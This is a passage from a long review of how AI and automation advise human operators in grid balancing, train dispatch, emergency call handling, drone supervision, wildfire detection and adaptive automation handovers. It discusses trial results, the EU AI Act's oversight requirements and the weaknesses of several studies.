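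Automation removed the extra work of following advice, but the usage rate no longer indicates trust, because operators don't decide each time whether to follow the tool. They may now struggle instead to stay alert to rare mistakes in a process that runs without them. Steiner works for Swissgrid and gives no figures on workload, errors or how often operators correct the autopilot. Balancing is still a better candidate for full automation than many grid tasks, because the decisions are frequent and similar and much of the benefit is lower cost.

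### Rescheduling trains

Train dispatchers have a similar task. When a train runs late, it may need a stretch of track at the same time as another train, and delaying one of them can cause new conflicts further along the line. Dispatchers can change the order of trains, move one to another track or platform, or adjust its speed. A separate signalling system keeps two trains out of the same section of track, so a poor decision usually causes delays rather than a collision. Researchers can therefore test AI advice on working railways with less risk than on a grid close to its limits.

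Many dispatchers have little automated help. At the control centre in Malmö, Sweden, dispatchers rescheduled trains with a pen on printed graphs, according to Trafikverket's *MATRIX final report*. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a tool that Germany's national rail infrastructure company was piloting in six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. The tool searches for a plan that minimises total delay, giving priority to some trains, and usually looks about 20 minutes ahead.

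The tool relies mainly on conventional mathematical optimisation. Machine learning is used only to suggest, for some trains, where the search should start. Zieger and Richta rejected a purely learned system because its choices would be hard to explain and it would be hard to prove that it treated competing train companies fairly. Each search is limited to 60 seconds, and the tool uses the result only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible. For example, if the best plan found has a total weighted delay of 100 minutes, the software must have proved that no plan could get below 90.

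Railway dispatchers do not always use the tool's recommendations, even when the plans are good. Recommendations appear in a separate window, so a dispatcher has to read one, find the trains on the main display, decide whether the advice makes sense, and telephone the signaller who will carry it out. Zieger and Richta report that dispatchers are especially likely not to carry out recommendations when they are under stress and there are many conflicts. If each recommendation took two minutes to handle, ten in an hour would take 20 minutes, but 40 would take 80. The tool is then hardest to use during disruptions, which the company built it to handle.

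The planned version will show a warning symbol next to the conflict on the main display. The dispatcher will click on it, see the proposed change and accept or reject it. The software will then pass an accepted change to the signaller, who can also reject it, and the two will need to talk only if they disagree. Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* reports that the company aims for a fully digital process by 2027. The planned version should remove most of the extra work, but it will also make accepting advice without checking it easier. With fewer phone calls, dispatchers and signallers may also know less about each other's problems.

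Zieger and Richta do not compare trust, workload or delays with and without the tool. Balfe's *Impact of automation*, an older experiment on conventional automation, measured some of these under three degrees of automation in rail signalling. Signallers either set all the routes themselves, used predefined paths, or supervised software that set routes from the timetable. Their workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruptions, and performance varied least between people with the most automated version. However, the disruptions affected the trains and, like the stuck valve in the nuclear study, were not failures of the automation, so the result does not show how people would cope with software that set the wrong route.

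Mussi and colleagues report that railways are considering two roles for AI. In one, dispatchers and AI both propose changes and check each other's suggestions. In the other, the AI reschedules trains by itself while supervisors adjust its priorities. The second role would give dispatchers less practice for the emergencies they would still have to handle.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to

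- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. GridOptions may not qualify, because operators decide whether to use the plans it suggests. An AI system that disconnected lines to protect the grid would be a clearer case. The list doesn't mention railways. The Act leaves railway equipment mainly to EU rail law, and the Commission has to take requirements such as those in Article 14 into account when it adds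 to that law.

These requirements were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by the starting date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so some control rooms could keep using older advisory systems that never had to meet Article 14.

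Giving operators a button to reject advice does not show that they can tell when the advice is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not reliably prevent people from following wrong advice, so a warning in training is weak evidence that operators will resist it. To test this, a grid company could run a simulator session with normal time pressure, give GridOptions an outdated record of which lines are in service, and count how many operators notice the error before they order the recommended switching.

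## AI assistance in emergency dispatch and disaster response

An emergency dispatcher has only what a caller says to go on, whereas grid operators have live measurements of the lines they control. The caller may be panicking, speaking a second language or standing in a different room from the patient. The dispatcher has to judge within a minute or two what is wrong, whom to send and what the caller should do in the meantime. In a storm or wildfire, calls can multiply within minutes, and many will describe situations that are rare in the everyday calls an AI system learned from.

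AI is spreading in emergency dispatch. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating it, so the figure includes centres still considering it. The 740 respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes AI as decision support that can help with staff shortages. *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025), which presents a survey by NENA, the 911 association, and a software vendor, also reports more system outages and names burnout as a top concern.

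### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether AI could help. Their system, early by today's standards, analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen without blocking other work. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a physician.

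A computer randomly showed or hid the alert in each of 5,242 calls with a suspected cardiac arrest. The researchers then excluded false alerts, repeat calls, calls where someone had already started CPR and a few other groups, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time until the software detected it | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
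| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Average time until CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition, calculated from the counts, is about −2 to +7 percentage points, so the results are compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or none. The trial did not test whether more patients survived.

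Yet across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. It also gave many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions. Its false-alarm rate was 2.6%, but only about one call in 150 concerned an arrest, so most of its alerts were false, as the base-rate formula predicts.

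### Where the benefit was lost

An alert helps only if the software is running, the software detects the arrest, the dispatcher would not have detected it alone, and the alert changes what the dispatcher does. The trial's figures allow a rough estimate of how many arrests meet each successive condition.

| Step | Arrests remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The software was running | 747 |
| It detected the arrest | 635 |
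| The dispatcher would have missed the arrest without help | 60 |
| The dispatcher recognised it because of the alert | 17, or perhaps none |

The first loss was avoidable, because the servers were too small and the software missed a quarter of all calls. The largest drop came at the third step, where dispatchers who saw no alert still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software had detected. Blomberg and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a 10-point improvement, but recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

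Alerts also saved little time, although the software detected arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did. Dispatchers who saw an alert took 20 seconds to recognise the arrest, and those whose alert was hidden took 22 seconds from the moment it would have appeared. Those who saw an alert seem to have kept questioning the caller much as they would have without it.

Dispatchers had some reason to distrust the alerts. More than four in five were false, and according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool gave no explanation for its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The whole centre saw only about five alerts a day, so the number of alerts was not the problem. But only about one of the five was true, so an individual dispatcher had few chances to see the software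 get it right.

If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests across both groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or 28 for each additional arrest recognized. That is an increase of only 2.7%, which a city might accept on a quiet night, but when every ambulance is busy, each unnecessary response delays help for someone else.

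Dispatchers who saw alerts recognised 296 cardiac arrests but started CPR instructions in only 206 calls, sometimes perhaps because the caller could not reach the patient. ChatCPR, a newer AI system, is meant to help with this step by coaching the caller. In Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR*, one of the system's developers writes that it outperformed human dispatchers in every comparison on recorded 911 calls. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* reports that the study used 12 calls and describes it as a proof of concept. Researchers can use recorded calls to check whether the instructions are complete, but not whether a frightened caller would follow them.

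### What later studies add

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found 18. Only two were randomised trials, one of them the Copenhagen trial. Another study, by Byrsell and colleagues, evaluated a cardiac-arrest detector already in service. It recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers, a lead close to that of the Copenhagen software. A 2023 analysis of the detector's errors found that it often missed arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or faced a language barrier. Dispatchers would find many of those calls hard too, which limits how much they and the detector can make up for each other's mistakes.

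Only two of the 18 studies used large language models, and both used simulated calls or written scenarios. In one, GPT-4o Mini chose the same highest-priority ambulance request as paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous. Newer models may do better. However, agreement with experts on written cases does not show what dispatchers will do with the advice during a call.

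The second randomised trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), had a more encouraging result. It took place in two Swedish regions where patients with less urgent problems often wait for an ambulance. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher could select the waiting patients on screen and press a button. In half the cases, chosen at random, the system then marked the patient whom a machine-learning model ranked as most at risk. The dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and decided which patient to send the ambulance to.

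Ambulance crews later measured the patients' vital signs, and the researchers used these to calculate a standard score of how ill each patient was. Dispatchers had sent the first ambulance to the patient with the highest score in 68.3% of the 660 cases with advice, compared with 62.5% of the 585 cases without it. Ties counted as correct, so choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. The advice therefore nearly doubled the dispatchers' margin over chance. Showing dispatchers the model's ranking also increased how often they sent the first ambulance to its top-ranked patient, from 54.0% to 80.9%.

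The difference in correct choices was only just significant (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. They had to estimate some missing vital signs, and they warn that using different random numbers to do so could make the result non-significant. Dispatchers may also have repeated requests that first came back without advice. Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high. The trial is better evidence that dispatchers will follow such advice than that patients benefit from it.

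The Swedish task suited AI advice better than the Danish one. Swedish dispatchers did only slightly better than chance without help, so they had plenty of room to improve, while dispatchers in Copenhagen already recognised most of the arrests. Following the advice in the Swedish task also required no extra ambulance, since one patient had to go first anyway. In Copenhagen, acting on a false alert used up an emergency crew.

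Displaying the model's confidence made little difference to whether dispatchers followed its advice. They followed high-confidence advice 81.7% of the time and low-confidence advice 80.3%, although the high-confidence advice would have been right in 78.5% of cases and the low-confidence advice in 67.4%. But being more selective would have helped them little. The researchers estimated that dispatchers would have chosen correctly 72.2% of the time if they had followed all the advice, and 71.8% if they had followed only the high-confidence advice and otherwise decided for themselves.

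### Seattle's prompts

Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, revealed that the Seattle Fire Department had been using AI to prompt 911 dispatchers without the public knowing. According to GeekWire, software from the Danish company Corti listens to every 911 medical call and prompts dispatchers to direct some callers to a nurse-staffed call centre in Texas instead of sending an ambulance. The live prompts began in December 2023, but the department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August 2026, still labels the tool a pilot.

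A wrong prompt is more dangerous in Seattle than in Copenhagen because it can deny or delay an ambulance for someone who needs one, whereas a false cardiac-arrest alert can send an ambulance to someone who doesn't. The department's medical director credited the software with increasing the number of calls that went to the nurse line, which shows that dispatchers act on the prompts but not whether they should. A useful evaluation would count how many diverted patients soon needed an ambulance or a hospital bed, and compare them with similar patients whose dispatchers saw no prompt.

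The department may find this hard to do. FireRescue1 reports that when city officials asked about response times for lower-level calls, the department answered that tracking them was up to AMR, its ambulance contractor. It also said the AI supports its human dispatchers. But a dispatcher who never learns what happened to diverted callers cannot tell which prompts were wrong, and so cannot judge how much to trust the tool.

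### Waiting to be asked, or interrupting

A tool that operators must start themselves doesn't interrupt them, but they may not use it. In the Capital Region of Denmark, dispatchers can summon nearby volunteers to a suspected cardiac arrest. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reported that dispatchers summoned them in only 57% of eligible cases. Dispatchers also had to start the Swedish risk tool themselves. About 12,650 eligible patients waited more than half an hour for an ambulance, which usually indicates a shortage, but dispatchers entered only 4,207 patients into comparisons. They were supposed to leave some out, for instance when distance decided the matter, so the gap overstates how often they neglected the tool.

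Automation can remove that step. EENA's *From manual routines to life-saving automation* describes a 2024 pilot in three Swedish regions in which conventional software alerted volunteers automatically and 11 times faster. Whether this is wise depends on what triggers the alert. If the Copenhagen software had summoned volunteers without a dispatcher's judgement, more than four in five of its alerts would have sent them to someone who was not in cardiac arrest.

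A tool that interrupts also becomes less useful in a surge. Suppose a storm increases calls tenfold while the number of cardiac arrests stays the same. With the Copenhagen software's accuracy, false alerts would also increase about tenfold, and the share of alerts that were true would fall from 18% to about 2%. Dispatchers would face a growing number of alerts, much as Waymo's remote staff faced a growing queue of requests in the San Francisco power cut, but each alert would also be less likely to be true.

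The Swedish design suggests a compromise in which the system gives advice when the operator already has to make the decision. It could rank waiting patients automatically whenever an ambulance became free, so dispatchers wouldn't have to remember to ask. In the trial, the median time from opening a comparison to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with advice and 202 seconds without. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it gives some reason to expect that advice at that moment would save time in a busy period.

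### Assistants for drone operators

AI may also help people who supervise drones in disaster response. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes a 2024 NASA simulation in which ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones mapping a wildfire. In some trials one drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in others worsening visibility threatened all four drones. Half the time, the pilots had an assistant that displayed a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a response once the score reached 50. They could type "why" to ask for its reasons.

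In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant based on a vision-language model, an AI that interprets both images and text. Participants monitored a simulated drone that helped assess casualties.

| | Dulchinos and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 certified drone pilots | 7 people, all used to fast keyboard games |
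| Time on task | Four trials of about 15 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Assistant | Scripted scores and recommendations | AI guidance and prompts |
| Order of conditions varied | Yes | Not reported |
| Workload with the assistant | 20.9, against 22.4 without; not significant | About 1 point lower on three 5-point scales; no significance test |
| Trust, out of 5 | 4.55 with, 4.33 without; not significant | 4.64 with; not asked without |
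| Performance | Actions and response times | Not reported |

The two studies hardly contradict each other. Saha and colleagues found lower ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration with the AI, but seven people and five minutes provide very little evidence. If everyone tried the AI second, practice could explain some of the improvement. In the NASA study, workload was low even without help, and the scenario meant to be harder did not raise it, so the assistant had little workload to reduce.

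Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, but how often pilots responded to problems differed greatly. All ten pilots responded to both the failing battery and the poor visibility when they had the assistant, compared with two for the battery and five for the visibility when they didn't. Eight pilots therefore responded to the battery only with the assistant, and none only without it. If the assistant made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. The five-to-none split for visibility is weaker evidence, with a probability of about 6%.

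Most pilots missed the failing battery without the assistant, yet average ratings of situation awareness were almost identical with the assistant (27.3) and without it (27.4). People cannot report overlooking something they still don't know about, so researchers would have missed the assistant's main benefit if they had used only the questionnaires.

Nine of the ten pilots strongly agreed that the assistant was useful, and nearly all followed its recommendations. But the researchers had scripted its messages to match the events, so the study does not show whether pilots would notice bad advice. Several pilots wanted the assistant to give its reasons without being asked.

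### Watching for smoke

Some fire agencies use AI to find fires before anyone reports them. In 2023 California's state fire agency began using it to look for smoke in images from more than 1,000 cameras. In the first two months, it identified 77 fires before anyone called 911. Its value depends on how much earlier the warnings came and how many false alarms staff had to check, and the count doesn't measure either.

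Published test results give some idea of how much checking operators might have to do. In 2022, Anshuman Dewangan and colleagues described SmokeyNet, a model that detects wildfire smoke in camera images. It flagged about 76% of the test images that showed smoke, and about 90% of its flags were correct. But roughly half the test images showed smoke, a far higher share than a camera normally records. The figures imply that the model also flagged about 9% of the images without smoke.

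At that rate, the model would raise about 65 false flags on a day without fire for a camera that takes one picture a minute for 12 hours. With 1,000 cameras and ten seconds to check each flag, staff would spend about 180 hours a day looking at clouds, dust and fog. A working system can sharply reduce the number of flags by raising the threshold, requiring smoke in several pictures in a row, or grouping repeated flags of the same cloud, but each of these measures can delay the detection of a real fire. Agencies that publish how many fires their AI detected first should therefore also publish the number of flags and the hours staff spent checking them.

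### Warning the public

A trained dispatcher can check an AI alert about possible smoke, but people who receive a public warning may have no way to check it before deciding whether to leave their homes. Dispatcher alerts and public warnings therefore need different thresholds, and good results with one do not justify using AI for the other. For example, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in 2024 that AI could predict extreme floods on rivers without gauges up to five days ahead, about as reliably as a leading global system could on the same day. This is useful for public forecasts, but they did not test whether the forecasts help emergency staff make better decisions.

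False public warnings may lead to more deaths later. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. These were conventional warnings, and the areas may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the cry-wolf effect.

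Errors with conventional alerting systems show the risks of warning too widely or too late. On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near one wildfire to phones across the whole county, which has about 10 million residents. In Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025, a firefighter asked dispatchers at 4:22 a.m. to send residents a flood alert. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it, and some residents received nothing for more than an hour. Earlier detection by AI would not have shortened that wait. Agencies can reduce such delays by deciding beforehand who may send a warning at night, and can avoid warning too widely by having that person check the affected area on a map before sending it.

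## Automation that adapts to the operator and who decides the handover

A dispatcher has far more to do during a storm than on a quiet night, but most automation gives the same help in both. Adaptive automation changes how much it does according to the task or the operator's state. Designers hope it will relieve overloaded operators and give more work to those whose attention is drifting. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes this aim as keeping the operator within a band of "proper" workload.

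### The loop and its thresholds

An adaptive system collects data on the task and the operator, such as the number of aircraft in a sector, recent errors or heart rate, and uses them to estimate the operator's workload. It compares the estimate with one or more thresholds and, when the estimate crosses one, takes over part of the task or hands part of it back. This changes the operator's workload, which in turn changes the next estimate.

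This feedback can make control switch back and forth between the pilot and the autopilot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot's workload is 65 out of 100 when steering by hand and 50 when the autopilot steers. The system estimates workload once a minute and turns the autopilot on if the estimate is 60 or more, and off otherwise. It turns the autopilot on at 65, off at 50, and on again at 65. The switching continues for as long as the task demands stay the same, even though the estimate is accurate.

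Separate thresholds for switching on and off prevent this. In the last column of the table, the autopilot switches on when the estimate reaches 60 and stays on until the estimate falls to 35. The demand eases in the fifth minute.

| Minute | Workload if steering by hand | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | By hand, 65 | By hand, 65 |
| 2 | 65 | Autopilot, 50 | Autopilot, 50 |
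| 3 | 65 | By hand, 65 | Autopilot, 50 |
| 4 | 65 | Autopilot, 50 | Autopilot, 50 |
| 5 | 45 | By hand, 45 | Autopilot, 30 |
| 6 | 45 | By hand, 45 | By hand, 45 |

The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the relief the automation gives. If the relief is r and the estimate can be wrong by up to e in either direction, control will not flip during a steady task as long as

on threshold − off threshold > r + 2e.

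With a gap of 25 and a relief of 15, the system can tolerate errors of just under 5 points. With a wider gap, it could tolerate larger errors, but the pilot would get the steering back later. Even with a gap of 25, the autopilot stays on until the workload of steering by hand has fallen to 50, although the pilot could manage anything below 60.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of CODA, an AI assistant for controllers. CODA rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state from 1 to 3, both now and in the near future. It takes a weighted average of the two ratings for each factor and uses the highest of the three averages to choose its mode. The design uses separate thresholds, and the estimate must also stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time before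 CODA changes mode. With equal weights, traffic rated 2 now and 3 in the near future would score 2.5, so help could start before the peak.

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, argues that cycling between manual and automatic control is a problematic long-term strategy because each handover disrupts the operator's work. For example, if an operator needs ten seconds to settle after each change, switching once a minute would take up a sixth of their time.

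### Errors in the workload estimate

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reviews several ways to trigger a change in automation. A system can respond to critical events, such as an engine failure, but these do not show how well the operator is coping. It can respond to the operator's performance, but it usually acts only after performance has declined. It can also use a model that predicts workload from the current tasks, though a simple model predicts the same workload for a novice and a veteran.

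Adaptive automation can also use signals from the body, which are available even when the operator is thinking hard and pressing no buttons. But heart rate also rises with heat, movement and fear, and pupils widen in dim light. Averaging the signal over a longer period reduces noise but adds delay. Bailey and colleagues calculated their measure of brain activity over a moving 20-second window, so ten seconds after a sudden change, half the data would still be from before the change.

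If overload is rare, most reports of it can be false. Suppose an operator is overloaded in 5% of minutes, and the system detects 80% of those minutes but also reports overload in 10% of the rest. Only about 30% of its reports would be correct. If it took over a task whenever it reported overload, it would be over-intrusive and would still leave the operator without help in a fifth of the overloaded minutes.

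CODA is designed not to take over a task by itself when its estimate of the controller's mental state is uncertain, though it may still suggest doing so. This protects controllers only if the system detects the uncertainty. It would not stop CODA from acting on a wrong estimate that it rated as certain.

### A temporary return to manual control

Some of the best evidence for adaptive automation comes from a method that needs little or no sensing. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people do tracking and fuel tasks for three 30-minute sessions while conventional automation handled the engine task. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group had to take over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had monitored the automation poorly had to take over. The control groups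 kept the automation throughout.

All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual control, both adaptive groups detected significantly more. Returning control on a schedule helped without any measurement of the operators, so the benefit did not depend on identifying the right moment. Working on the engines may have refreshed people's knowledge of them, as Bainbridge would expect, or reminded them that the engines needed watching. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual period, so it does not show how often a pilot on a ten-hour flight would need to take manual control.

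In *Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems*, Avril, Navarro and colleagues (2020) gave some of their 80 students two manual sessions during a 90-minute experiment. These sessions affected how long students looked at the automated task. A change in looking time is weaker evidence than better detection, because people can look at a problem without acting on it, as the test-track drivers did.

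Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied the level of automation (what the automation did) and how long it stayed on in each cycle. People worked on a changing control task and also monitored a gauge. The level had the most influence on the control task and on situation awareness. How long the automation stayed on mattered more for workload and gauge monitoring, which improved when automation ran the control task for more of the time. The level that gave the best performance did not do so on the schedule that worked best overall, so designers cannot choose level and schedule separately.

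More manual work improved monitoring in the 1996 study, while more automation improved it in Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment, because people were monitoring different things. In 1996 they monitored the automated task itself, and doing that task by hand for a while helped them monitor it. In 2004 monitoring the gauge was always the person's job, and automating the other work left more attention for it.

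Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies in *Teaming With Technology* and reported that adaptive automation improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.50. These figures are approximate, and the paper does not list the studies behind them. Some of the studies compared adaptive automation with manual work, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all.

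### Switching by brain and heart signals

Bailey and colleagues tested whether brain signals can choose a better moment for the change. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 students and calculated

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta),

where the Greek letters stand for the strength of the signal in three frequency bands. The index ran from about 2 to 20, with higher values meaning more engagement, and the system updated it every two seconds. Changes in the index switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control.

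Half the students controlled the switching with their own signals. Each of the others received the schedule of switches that a student in the first group had produced. Both groups therefore had the same number of switches, but only the first group's were timed to their own state. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Students prone to complacency had better situation awareness when their own signals controlled the switching, but this comparison rests on about five students per group, because the researchers had divided the 40 students by type of control, system reliability and complacency.

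Other experiments found clearer benefits. In three earlier studies that Bailey and colleagues cite, people tracked better with brain-based switching. In 2007 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used physiological signals to decide when to help people controlling simulated drones. Performance improved more than it did with randomly timed help, and it improved further when the researchers set the trigger for each person instead of using a group average. The timing of help can therefore matter, but a system may need adjusting to each operator to get it right.

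The effect of a trigger signal also depends on how the system responds to it. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared triggers based on heart rate with triggers based on performance, each of which reallocated either the whole function or only part of it. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but people whose heart rate triggered a partial change made nearly 114% more errors than people in the other combinations. Heart rate did not have this effect when it triggered a complete change, so the signal alone does not explain the errors. In a second experiment, Lagu found no strong evidence that the level of automation settled within 30 minutes. Many laboratory sessions are shorter than that, so they may not show how people work with an adaptive system once it has settled, if it does.

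### The US Army's study of aviators

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) examined how the handover of control should happen once a system determines that one is needed. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 qualified aviators, averaging 2,590 flying hours, each completed four ten-minute sessions. They had to respond to warning lights, set radios after spoken instructions, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel at the same time. Conventional automation could do any of the four tasks, with a target score of 85% on the tracking task and 80% on the other three.

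The system estimated workload from a model covering 192 combinations of task states, without using signals from the aviators' bodies. The estimate covered the past 10 seconds and was projected 5 seconds ahead. In a voluntary handover, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In a forced handover, the system made the change itself and the aviator could not overrule it. Two of the four sessions used a "transparent" display, with a panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds, and the other two used an "opaque" display without the panel.

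Vogl and colleagues found that transparent displays raised workload (p = 0.002), while transparency alone did not significantly change trust (p = 0.098). Voluntary handovers preserved comprehension (p < 0.001) and improved trust (p = 0.002). The team recommends opaque displays and voluntary handovers as the default, with explanations available on request or in training.

The table shows the average of the published results for each type of display and handover. The last column shows which choice significantly affected each measure.

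| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | Forced | Voluntary | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 60.8 | Neither |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | Display |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | 65.7 | 66.9 | Display |
| Radio score | 54.7 | 58.7 | 44.3 | 69.2 | Handover |
| Perception, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 | Handover |
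| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.84 | Both |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | Display |
| Trust in the system's performance, out of 7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | Neither |
| Looking at the fuel task while it was automated | 15% | 23% | 26% | 13% | Handover |

The conclusion about workload does not fit these figures. Aviators rated their workload almost the same with both displays. The displays differed significantly on only two workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, and both were better with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues had reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and may have misread the direction when interpreting the results. Their overall test combined several statistical components whose signs are arbitrary, so it cannot show which display was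 more demanding. Unless the published averages are wrong, the study gives no good reason to hide the panel.

The situation awareness results have the same problem. Vogl and colleagues write that opaque displays improved projection (anticipating what comes next), but the average projection score was more than twice as high with the transparent display. Comprehension was somewhat better with the opaque display.

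The case for voluntary handovers is stronger. Aviators scored much better on the radio task and on comprehension when they decided on the handover themselves. However, one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. People remember a switch they pressed more easily than one that changed without them, so the higher comprehension scores may not mean that the aviators understood the rest of the situation better.

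The evidence on trust comes mainly from where people looked. Aviators spent about half as much time looking at the automated fuel task when they had chosen to automate it, while their questionnaire ratings of trust hardly changed. Vogl and colleagues interpret the shorter looking time as better-calibrated trust, but it could also mean complacency, because the automation was designed to score well below perfect and so warranted some monitoring.

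The laboratory task limits what the results can show about flying. Nobody was in danger, the simulator did not move, and each session lasted only ten minutes, whereas trust may change over weeks of use. The forced handovers were harsher than those of many real systems because aviators had no way to reverse them. The study also did not include an unconscious or disoriented pilot, for whom a forced takeover could save the aircraft. Vogl and colleagues accept forced takeovers in emergencies if the system gives a clear reason and a quick way to regain control.

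### Adaptable automation and the work of choosing

With adaptable automation, the operator decides when to change the division of work, so the changes don't come as a surprise. But operators have to notice that they need help, choose what to hand over and set it up, all of which takes attention.

Bailey and colleagues measured this burden in a second experiment, where students pressed a button to automate the tracking task for ten seconds. These students did worse on a resource-management task and reported higher workload than students who received the same schedule of changes without choosing it. They also reported higher workload than students whose brain signals controlled the switching, though performance did not differ significantly between those two groups.

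The ten-second limit may explain much of the extra work, since keeping the task automated for a minute took six presses. The system suggested a change to the Army aviators when it predicted that one would help, and they rated their workload no higher with voluntary handovers than with forced ones. The extra work of choosing therefore seems to depend on how often operators have to choose and how much help they get with the decision.

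Giving operators the choice may have other benefits. Johnson cites experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident with adaptable automation than with adaptive automation. Automation that stepped in when performance dropped sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. Under low stress, no type of automation had a clear advantage in performance on the main task.

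If handing over a task takes c seconds of attention and saves s seconds in each minute afterwards, the operator recovers the time after c/s minutes. For a task that takes 20 seconds to hand over and saves 5 seconds a minute, that is four minutes. An operator who expects a long busy period should hand the task over, but one who is already behind may never have 20 seconds to spare. Overloaded people may also concentrate so hard on one problem that they do not notice they need help. Adaptable automation can therefore leave operators without support when they need it most.

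### Delegation through pre-agreed plays

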